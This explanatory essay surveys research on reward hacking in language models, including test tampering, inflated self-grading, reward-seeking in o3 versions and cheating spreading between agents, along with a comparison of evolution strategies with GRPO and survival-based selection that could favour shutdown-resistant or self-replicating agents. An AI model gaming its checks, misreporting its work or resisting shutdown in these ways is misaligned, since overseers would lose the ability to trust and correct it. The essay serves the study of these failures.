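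Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B cheated in 4.7% of attempts. After training on this reward alone, in most attempts it replaced the test with one that always passes. That is wireheading in the strict sense, since the test measures the answer. Another hack kept the test but replaced the problem with an easier one, which is closer to ordinary reward hacking.

The 4.7% was partly due to the researchers' earlier fine-tuning, which made the model explore hacks more consistently. The experiment therefore shows that reward can make a model that occasionally tampers do so usually, but it provides less evidence about whether a model that doesn't already tamper would start.

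Penalising the hacks that a monitor caught left the model with hacks that the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues' method leaves the reward unchanged, confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a set of extra parameters, and deletes those parameters after training. Hacking of every type fell to nearly zero. On a version of the task that allowed no hacks, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. So a trained agent can be protected against reward hacking, although here the protection came from engineers who could remove part of its network.

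### A verifier with a blind spot

A reward measurement can be flawed even when the model can't tamper with it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier, the program that decided the reward, checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so a model that copied the hint would pass.

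Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but acceptable to the verifier, and 40% were unacceptable to it. They then ran twenty rounds of reinforcement learning, during which reward rose and correctness fell. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, and 2.2% were correct.

This was reward hacking but not wireheading, because the verifier read the last two digits accurately and the model could not alter the verifier or its output. Checking every digit would have prevented the hack.

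It may seem odd that correctness collapsed, since the verifier accepted every correct answer too. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means a rate of change. In an invented example, the verifier accepts 60% of answers and half of those are wrong, so 30% are correct. If acceptance rises to 70% while the wrong share rises to 60%, only 28% are correct, although the average reward has gone up.

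For an idealised learner that follows the reward exactly, Moya and colleagues also worked out what drives $q$ upward. With $z=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which rises and falls with $q$,

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Each $\bar s$ is the direction to move the model's parameters to make one group of answers more likely: hacks ($H$), correct answers ($G$) or rejected answers ($N$). The first term in the brackets is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours hacks even more than correct answers. The second term is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers.

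The outcome therefore depends on the initial share of hacks among accepted answers. In simpler simulations, correctness and reward both improved when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start.

Nobody could have discovered the problem from the training record alone, even if it contained every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter. The record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct, because the training does not depend on whether answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor restricted to this record can tell the two cases apart, and that no adjustment based on it is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

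They solved this with audits, which reveal whether a particular accepted answer is correct. Training then pushes against the audited hacks in a direction chosen to leave the growth of acceptance unchanged, so the probability taken from hacks goes to correct answers. Correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter of them were.

An audit provides a second check on this model's behavior, separate from its reward, roughly as litter size does for a rat. But an auditor's label is also a measurement, so the method depends on how accurate the labels are.

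### Shaped by reward or seeking it

Llama's inflated grades don't show that it was seeking reward. Training could have built a habit of writing high grades in a model that never represented reward, a possibility Turner stresses. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers want, so watching the model doesn't settle which aim it has.

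In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's these preferences are swapped. The model is seeking reward to the extent that the copies' behaviour differs, with each leaning towards what its documents describe the grader as rewarding.

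Putting the invented claims in the prompt would have been simpler, but they were often implausible, and a model might not have believed them or might have recognised a test. One claim was that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop in computer code.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

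| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended very heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. Before it had read any documents, it already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing hardly changed its behavior. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its word nine times in ten.

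Choices of coding style showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when the documents set the grader against users or leadership. Later versions behaved much like earlier ones when the documents set two other parties against each other, so it is unlikely that they were simply more impressionable.

Training a model to cheat also had a large effect. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, and 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

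I would expect a general tendency to appear in other companies' models, and there the evidence is thin.

 

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. This was a project for a training course. The effect may need more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, or it may be peculiar to o3's run. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks within o3, and Højmark and colleagues found that models can game such evaluations when they recognise them as tests.

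Reward-seeking also differs from wireheading. The o3 versions did what they believed the grader would reward, but the promise test gave them no chance to control the grader. Højmark and colleagues think a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process, but this experiment did not test for that.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking grows during training, something must favour it over learning each task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

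In an invented example of how this could happen, a model trains on several kinds of task, each with a trick that earns full reward on that kind only. One general strategy, working out what the grader rewards and supplying it, earns full reward on every kind but starts with a millionth of the weight of each trick. Each update multiplies the weight of whatever earns reward by 1.1, and the 200 updates are divided equally among the kinds of task.

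| Kinds of task | Growth of each trick | Growth of the general strategy | Final weight of the general strategy relative to a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 million-fold | 190 million-fold | One millionth |
| 2 | 14,000-fold | 190 million-fold | About 1/73 |
| 4 | 117-fold | 190 million-fold | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 6.7-fold | 190 million-fold | 28 times |

The general strategy wins with ten kinds of task because it gains from all 200 updates, while each trick gains from only 20. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough.

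The resemblance to natural selection is close in the simplest case. Let $z$ be 1 for answers that show some trait and 0 for the rest, and suppose an update multiplies the probability of each answer by $w/\bar w$, where $w$ is larger for better-rewarded answers. The trait's frequency then changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

which is the selection term of the Price equation, with reward in the place of fitness. A habit that earns reward in many environments spreads for the same reason as a gene that helps its carriers in many habitats.

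But Moya and colleagues' experiment shows how far real networks depart from this simple case. Their mixture was 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. If $w$ is 2 for accepted answers and 1 for rejected ones, correct answers and hacks would each make up 37.5% after one update. Under pure selection, the two would stay level because they earn the same reward, and correctness would rise, but in the experiment it collapsed. A rat that breeds well doesn't alter other rats' genes, but all of a network's answers depend on the same parameters, so strengthening one answer changes the probability of others.

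A model that would try the general strategy once in a million attempts may never try it during training, and an update can't strengthen an answer that the model never gave. Similarly, natural selection can't spread a mutation that never occurs.

The largest difference between training and natural selection is still that training calculates $w$ from a reward, as the breeder does from a notebook. A model that sets its own reward can therefore raise $w$ however bad its work is.

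### How much models differ

The models that companies release vary widely in how often they cheat, whereas they should all cheat often if training on reward inevitably produced cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives figures for several others, including 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both Gemini models come from Google, so rates differ within a single developer as well as between developers.

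These rates cover more than wireheading. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The agent damaged something that mattered but didn't touch the scorer. A model's overall rate therefore doesn't show how often it would tamper with its reward.

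The UK's AI Security Institute found a narrower spread on cybersecurity tasks. All five models it tested cheated at least some of the time (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Cheating meant going outside the task or breaking its rules, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The institute thinks such behaviour depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not on capability alone. That fits Gray Swan's results, where some of the most capable models cheated least.

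Low rates for agents working alone may not hold for agents working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When these agents were then given a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work, 70% still cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This cheating can spread without any update to a model's parameters, because agents pick it up by reading one another's work.

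## Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning compared on one reward

Cheating rates for released models don't show whether the training process matters, because companies start from different models and reward different things. A cleaner test keeps the model and the reward the same and changes only the process, as Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) did in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They rewarded a language model only for brevity and compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies (ES), which improves a model by trying random changes to its parameters. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced short nonsense, and ES did not.

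### How evolution strategies works

Each round of ES has four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the model and add a small random number to every parameter in each copy.
2. Have each copy answer the same prompts, and score the answers with the reward function.
3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation, so that above-average copies get positive numbers and below-average copies get negative ones.
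4. Average the random changes, weighted by these adjusted scores, and move the original model in that direction. Then delete the copies.

In symbols,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,\qquad Z_n=\frac{R_n-\bar R}{s_R},\qquad R_n=R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_n)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\varepsilon_n$ is the random numbers in copy $n$, and $\sigma$ is the perturbation size. $R_n$ is the copy's score, $Z_n$ is its adjusted score, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. In an invented example with two copies, one has $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for some parameter and scores 8, and the other has $\varepsilon = -0.3$ and scores 2. Their adjusted scores are 1 and −1, so the parameter rises by $\alpha\,(0.5+0.3)/2$, or $0.4\alpha$.

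Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies for models with billions of parameters, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for models with a few million.

The reinforcement learning experiments used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method related to REINFORCE that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

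### Random parameters and random words

GRPO explores by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the probabilities the model assigns, so a 100-token answer involves 100 draws. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nonsense symbol that cuts the answer short, the symbol will appear at least once in about 95% of groups of 30 such answers. If the reward favours short answers, an answer with the symbol scores well, and the update makes the symbol more likely.

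ES randomly perturbs each copy of the model before the copy writes anything. In Qiu and colleagues' version, each copy then picks its most probable next token at every step, so the 1-in-1,000 symbol appears only if the perturbation makes it the most probable choice. Qiu and colleagues argue that exploring token by token encourages reward hacking because it gives a hack more chances to start.

### A reward for brevity

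The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training set contained just two questions, one of which was "3 + 5 =". Each question came with a shortest correct answer, $s$, and the reward for the model's answer, $y$, depended only on the difference in length:

$$R=-\,\lvert \mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{len}(s)\rvert$$

One of the eight test questions asked for a primary colour, with "Red" as the stored answer. "Red" earns the highest possible reward, but so does "x#q". A model that answers "x#q" is reward hacking but not wireheading, because it can't interfere with the count of characters.

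Each setting had four runs of 1,000 rounds. GRPO sampled 30 answers per prompt to match the 30 copies in ES, so both methods generated the same number of answers.

Qiu and colleagues also estimated KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. Each token contributes $r-\ln r-1$ to the estimate, where $r$ is the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the trained model. A token equally likely under both models contributes 0, and one that is ten times as likely under the trained model contributes about 1.4.

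The best answers score around 1 on the published reward scale. The table gives averages over runs, with standard deviations, for the settings that averaged above 0.85.

| Method | Drift penalty or perturbation size | Reward | Divergence | Did any run hack the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | Penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
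| GRPO | Penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | Penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES | Perturbation 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES | Perturbation 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

Even without a drift penalty, ES reached rewards similar to GRPO's, with less divergence and much less variation between runs. GRPO also avoided the hack when its penalty was large enough, but someone had to find a suitable value first.

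Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of the averages, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO runs that didn't hack the reward. This may explain why divergence is lowest for GRPO with no penalty, even though a drift penalty should reduce divergence. The table also doesn't give the number of hacked runs. The two ES settings total eight runs, and if each run had a one in four chance of hacking, there would still be about a 10% chance that none of them did.

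### Whether hacks are fragile

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that a hack rarely survives random changes to the parameters. ES scores only perturbed copies, so it improves the average score in a region around the model:

$$F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]\;\approx\;F(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial\theta_i^2}$$

$F(\theta)$ is the expected reward of the model itself. At a peak, the second derivatives are negative, and the narrower the peak, the more negative they are. The last term therefore penalizes a model whose high reward depends on very precise parameter values.

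In an invented example, a model that gives short, correct answers scores 0.90, and its perturbed copies average 0.88. A model that writes nonsense scores 1.00, but most of its copies go back to long answers, and they average 0.60. Reinforcement learning would favour the nonsense, while evolution strategies (ES) would favour the correct answers. But if the copies of the nonsense model averaged 0.95, ES would favour the nonsense too.

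Some readers doubted that hacks are fragile. In the discussion of *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, one participant pointed out that ES and reinforcement learning estimate the same gradient when the perturbations are very small. The participant accepted that larger perturbations favour broad peaks, but saw no reason for hacks to be on narrow ones. Whether an answer is a hack depends on what the designer wanted, which appears in neither the parameters nor the reward.

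Another participant imagined 1,000 copies, one of which finds a hack worth 100 while the others score 1. The hacking copy's adjusted score is about 31.6, and the others get about −0.03 each. With $\alpha$ set to half of $\sigma$, as Qiu and colleagues did in this experiment, the update moves the model about 1.6% of the way towards the hacking copy. If the hack works only very close to that copy, the next 1,000 copies will probably all miss it. If it works over a wide region, more copies will find it each round, and the model will end up there. ES produced the Atari player that exploited an unknown bug, so at least one hack was robust enough for ES to find and keep.

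The brevity experiment doesn't test the fragility explanation directly. ES may have avoided nonsense because nonsense is fragile, or because copies that always choose their most probable token rarely produce it. To separate these explanations, one could use a measurement suggested by a participant in the LessWrong discussion, which is to perturb a model that already hacks, by different amounts, and see how quickly its reward falls. Qiu and colleagues say they still need direct evidence for a related idea, that perturbing the parameters smooths a jagged reward.

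### Forgetting what the reward doesn't measure

A model that shows low divergence on eight short questions may still have lost other abilities. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With ES, the model stopped improving on Countdown after about 200 rounds, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed stable.

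This study tested only one ability the model had before training. The comparison was also not quite even, because its version of GRPO had a small drift penalty that ES lacked. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) removed the penalty in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and trained a larger Qwen model on four tasks in turn. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the ES-trained model fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO-trained one rose to 78.3%, so the penalty can't fully explain the difference between the methods. On an instruction-following test, however, ES gained 2.2 percentage points and GRPO lost 1.3.

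Hoy and colleagues trace the side effects of ES to a random walk. The adjusted scores have an average square of 1, so each round adds about $\alpha^2/N$ to the expected squared change in every parameter, even if the scores carry no useful information. With $d$ parameters and $T$ rounds, the distance from the original model is then roughly

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\approx\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

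Their model had about 4 billion parameters, with $\alpha = 0.00075$ and $N = 30$. The formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and Hoy and colleagues measured the same distances. The GRPO model had moved 1.0 and 1.8 at the same stages, so nearly all of the movement under ES was random. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) puts the ratio of irrelevant movement to improvement at 15,000 to 1.

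Random movement does little harm to the trained task if the reward hardly changes in those directions. It can still harm other abilities, because a copy that has lost some general knowledge scores as well as one that hasn't. Training on mathematics shifted the ES model's answers on chemistry by 0.62, in the same units as before, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. On the first task alone, ES had moved less than GRPO, 0.21 compared with 0.38. Qiu and colleagues' finding of lower divergence may therefore hold only for questions like those in training.

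How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. Hoy and colleagues found that training for 300 rounds per task clearly reduced performance on earlier tasks, while 100 rounds mostly didn't. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that ES moved models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO but largely preserved their performance on other tasks. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on a small training set. That explanation is plausible, since both studies that found losses used only 200 training examples per task.

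### Later comparisons of performance

Qiu and colleagues also reported that ES beat reinforcement learning on Countdown for all seven models they tried. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, ES reached 60.5% and the best reinforcement learning method reached 43.8%. Abdi and colleagues used the same ES method with two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. They suggest that differences in the GRPO code, the settings or the evaluation could explain the conflicting results. Hoy and colleagues found that ES matched or beat GRPO on single tasks. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that ES over all of a language model's parameters becomes "ineffective and unstable", and proposes searching a much smaller space.

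Studies find more consistently that ES leaves a model with a wider range of solutions than reinforcement learning does. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Qiu's laboratory, gave models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters several attempts at each mathematics problem. ES usually overtook reinforcement learning once a model had more than two attempts. Ba and colleagues' Llama model showed a similar pattern, averaging 47.1% on its first attempt after GRPO and 45.9% after ES. With 32 attempts, it found a correct answer 77.0% of the time after GRPO and 80.4% after ES, compared with 78.6% before either kind of training.

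These results fit Qiu and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning concentrates on a few high-scoring answers. If one of those answers is a hack, this concentration makes reward hacking worse. But Abdi, Hoy, Ba, Hayes and their colleagues all used tasks with checkable answers, so their results don't show whether the difference in reward hacking would replicate with other models or rewards.

### Robustness is different from survival

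In ES, a computer uses the scores to calculate one new model, then deletes every copy, including the best. Because no copy survives a round, the brevity result isn't evidence for survival as a criterion, despite the word "evolution" in the method's name. People still write the reward function, and the scores are as open to tampering as they are in GRPO.

ES adds a preference for behaviour that keeps its reward when the parameters change slightly. Natural selection can also favour this kind of robustness, as when evolving programs filled up with useless code that absorbed harmful mutations. But robust behaviour isn't necessarily honest. Giving itself full marks is simple behaviour for a model, and it may well survive small parameter changes better than skill at a difficult task does.

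Suppose a model grades its own answers, as in Africa and Ting's experiment, and ES trains it on those grades. If 20 of 30 copies give themselves 1.0 and the other 10 honestly give themselves 0.2, the adjusted scores are about 0.7 and −1.4. The update moves the model towards the copies that inflate their grades. Once all 30 copies give themselves 1.0, their scores are identical, so training on them can't move the model back towards honest grading.

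The LessWrong post proposed trying ES in an environment where reinforcement learning is known to produce reward hacking. The task Ward and colleagues used would suit this well. It is nearly the same number puzzle as Countdown, on which several groups have already trained models with ES, and the model supplies the test for its own answer, so it can tamper with that test.

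## Proposals to make survival the criterion for artificial agents

To get natural selection's protection against wireheading, an engineer would have to drop the written reward and select agents by whether they survive. Evolution strategies still uses a written reward.

Survival is an attractive criterion because an agent that had to earn its running costs, keep its customers or stay intact on a busy network would not last long if it did nothing but give itself full marks. The designer also wouldn't have to foresee every loophole, because almost any kind of failure could end the agent. Gwern makes a similar case for judging chief executives by results. A bad chief executive can follow every rule and still ruin the company, so it may be best to tie executives' pay to the share price, even though they will sometimes profit from events they had nothing to do with.

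### Designs that borrow from living things

Artificial life researchers have gone furthest in making survival the criterion. Ray's Tierra had no fitness function, and *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a newer system of 32-byte programs that must maintain their own copying code while evolving to perform tasks. In a control version, the system did the copying for them. Programs that copied themselves evolved to perform the same task from a wider range of ancestors than programs copied by the system. This supports leaving reproduction to the programs for the sake of variety, rather than as a way to prevent cheating.

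Homeostatic reinforcement learning borrows from the body instead of the population. The agent has internal quantities to keep near a set level, as an animal keeps its temperature and blood sugar, and its reward is the amount by which an action brings them closer to that level:

$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the agent's internal state at time $t$ and $D$ is its distance from the set level. Suppose a robot should keep its battery at 80%. Charging from 50% to 60% cuts the distance from 30 to 20 and earns a reward of 10, while charging from 80% to 90% loses 10, so the robot has no reason to charge past 80%. But it learns its battery level from a gauge. If it jams the gauge at 80%, it collects the reward, stops charging and eventually runs flat. Ring and Orseau's survival agent escaped this only because it received its own program by a route it couldn't falsify. Homeostasis is therefore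 an inner reward, and it still needs an outer criterion to eliminate robots that jam their gauges.

### A system trained on storage space

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) try to supply that outer criterion for language models. They object that researchers in artificial life and in open-ended learning, which aims to have agents keep acquiring new skills without a final goal, usually measure success by task scores or another model's judgment, even when they call the measure "survival". Dodgson and colleagues instead use storage space as the criterion, since an agent could keep backups of itself there.

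Their agent starts on one of several simulated, networked Linux computers. It explores, lists strategies for gaining space, and writes code to carry one out. The researchers add all of a run's steps to the training data only if the run gains space. After collecting about 4,500 examples, they fine-tune the original model on them and repeat the process with the improved version.

They did this with three copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, which they named Terese, Miri and Katalin. All three had the same treatment up to version 5 and different training data after that. The table shows the average share of total storage that each freed in separate tests.

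| Lineage | Training data from version 6 on | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | Everything collected so far | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Miri | The latest three versions' data | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | Data from the three best earlier versions | 4.3% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

The models learned something general. On Windows-based systems, which none of them had trained on, Terese's last version freed 15.7% of the space, compared with 3.6% for the untrained model. Katalin reached 11.6% in version 10 and then collapsed. Dodgson and colleagues attribute the collapse to training on peak performances, which didn't fit together into a coherent set of skills. That may be right, but there was only one lineage per method, and luck alone can evidently produce large differences, since Terese was already freeing twice as much as Miri at version 5, when their training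 had been identical.

More of the models' code eventually ran, but in later versions of Terese and Katalin the first attempt always failed during data collection. Dodgson and colleagues think the models had learned to fail on purpose because error messages are informative. Another possible explanation is the way the training data was collected. Every step of a successful run was added with equal credit, including failed attempts, so a successful run with failures supplied more examples than one without. Failing first could therefore have become more common whether or not it helped to free any space.

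Dodgson and colleagues overstate their case when they say that their design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy. A program measures the change in storage and uses the measurement to choose the training data. If an agent could make a computer report space that wasn't there, the false gain might well enter the training data. Storage also didn't keep any agent alive, since it was the researchers who copied the models, and they went on training Katalin after its collapse. The agent's instructions also stated that its goal was to free up space for backups. So the system has a written score, although one that is harder to fake than a grade the model gives itself.

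### Selection for staying switched on

The measurement rewarded agents for taking over space. An agent kept doing so until it had all it could get or had damaged the network so badly that the researchers had to generate a new one. Gray Swan counted it as cheating when an agent deleted another team's file to free up space, but by this criterion the deletion would have been a success. Dodgson and colleagues made the agents work out how to reach the other computers partly to see how long a model would take to unlearn its trained refusal to write potentially destructive code.

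Real persistence would also favour agents that are hard to turn off. Suppose operators try to shut down 10% of a company's agents every month and replace them with copies of agents that are still running. Most agents comply, but at first 1% have a quirk that makes the shutdown fail half the time. Each month the ratio of quirky agents to the rest grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90, and after five years the quirky ones make up about 21% of the total. This can happen without any agent wanting to survive, since the quirk could be as simple as a habit of restarting after an error.

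In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that this sort of selection will happen even if nobody proposes it. AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and some systems spread more than others, which satisfies Lewontin's three conditions. Competition between companies and between countries then pushes people to hand over more decisions and check fewer of them, which gives agents with loose constraints an advantage. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law may behave lawfully nearly all the time, but unlike an agent told not to break the law, it can still commit a crime when that would be useful.

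Hendrycks expects agents that deceive people, gather power and protect themselves to win out for similar reasons. A few careful developers wouldn't prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them. It could also happen fast, because selection acts over generations, and AI systems might go through millions of them in a human lifetime. Hendrycks presents the scenario as speculative, and much of it depends on how far people stop checking.

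### Domesticated and feral machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, but people often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

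Boudry and Friederich think what matters is who controls reproduction, and so far people do. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. AI companies also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, so useful features don't pass only from parent to offspring in small steps. Market competition needn't make AI less safe either. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers care about crashes and regulators set standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and engineers understand less about how it works, but they see no reason why this should favour selfishness.

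This is a good reply to Hendrycks about AI as companies now develop it. Someone who wants survival to be the criterion can't use it, because they propose to take the choice away from the breeder. Boudry and Friederich also point out that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems for killing. By Boudry and Friederich's definition, Dodgson and colleagues' agents were fully domesticated, and their breeders selected them for taking over storage.

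Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would "go feral", like escaped pigs, and Hendrycks's conclusions would apply. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines an army selecting robots almost purely by survival. The army walls off a jungle and leaves millions of robots to fight over a factory inside. The winners use the factory to make more of themselves, and each generation is deadlier than the last.

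Researchers disagree about how close this is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises on its own. According to The NESS (2026), they expect cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem settings. Parasites did evolve in Tierra. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks they overstate how near the danger is, but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't act on the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

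Even the people who disagree most about Hendrycks's prediction would not want designers to set up uncontrolled reproduction on purpose.

### Losing the purpose along with the proxy

Replacing a proxy reward with survival removes the only statement of what the designer wants. Even if the designer found a way to contain the agents, nothing would steer them towards that goal.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, work out what selection would favour instead in a simple case. Many copies of an agent face the same choice between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations the environment copies only the agents that finished the task, and in the other 20% only those that obeyed the rule. Each successful agent leaves $m$ copies. If a share $f$ of the agents finish the task, the population's long-run growth rate is

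$$\ln m + 0.8\ln f + 0.2\ln(1-f)$$

If they all finish the task, the whole population dies out the first time the environment favours the rule. Growth is fastest at $f = 0.8$, where the population multiplies by about $0.61m$ in a typical generation, compared with $0.5m$ for an even split. Yet each agent in the fastest-growing population succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while an agent that always finished the task would succeed 80% of the time. Selection spreads the population's bets by keeping a fifth of the agents on the choice that usually fails. A customer who hires a single agent has no use for this. (The result depends on all copies facing the same conditions. If each faced its own, always finishing the task would be best.)

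If the environment never favours following the rule, as in a test that checks only whether the task is complete, selection always favours breaking it. Brennan and colleagues therefore suggest having people supply the rewards, a process they call socialization. An agent that keeps count of what people rewarded in each kind of situation will, with enough experience, match their choices. But people's judgements are also proxies. Brennan and colleagues assume that agents can't manipulate their evaluators, so their model doesn't show whether socialization would still work if an agent tried to.

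### Failures that come too late

Selection improves a population by removing agents that fail. Earlier calculations showed that this requires many separate lineages and a population large enough to absorb the losses, but neither helps if a single failure would be disastrous.

Brennan and colleagues' model puts numbers on this. Consider a rule that people never want broken, and an agent that begins with no leaning either way. After $n$ encounters in which people rewarded obedience, its chance of breaking the rule at the next one is $1/(n+2)$. The chance that it never breaks the rule in 139 encounters is then

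$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\dots\times\frac{139}{140}=\frac{1}{140}$$

or 0.7%, and on average it breaks the rule 4.5 times. That may be acceptable if the rule concerns office manners. If it concerns releasing a virus, the lesson arrives after the harm. The designer can build in a prohibition, which never fails in this way, but must then be sure the rule is right. If people actually want the forbidden action in 5% of cases, a population that never takes it dies out after 20 encounters on average.

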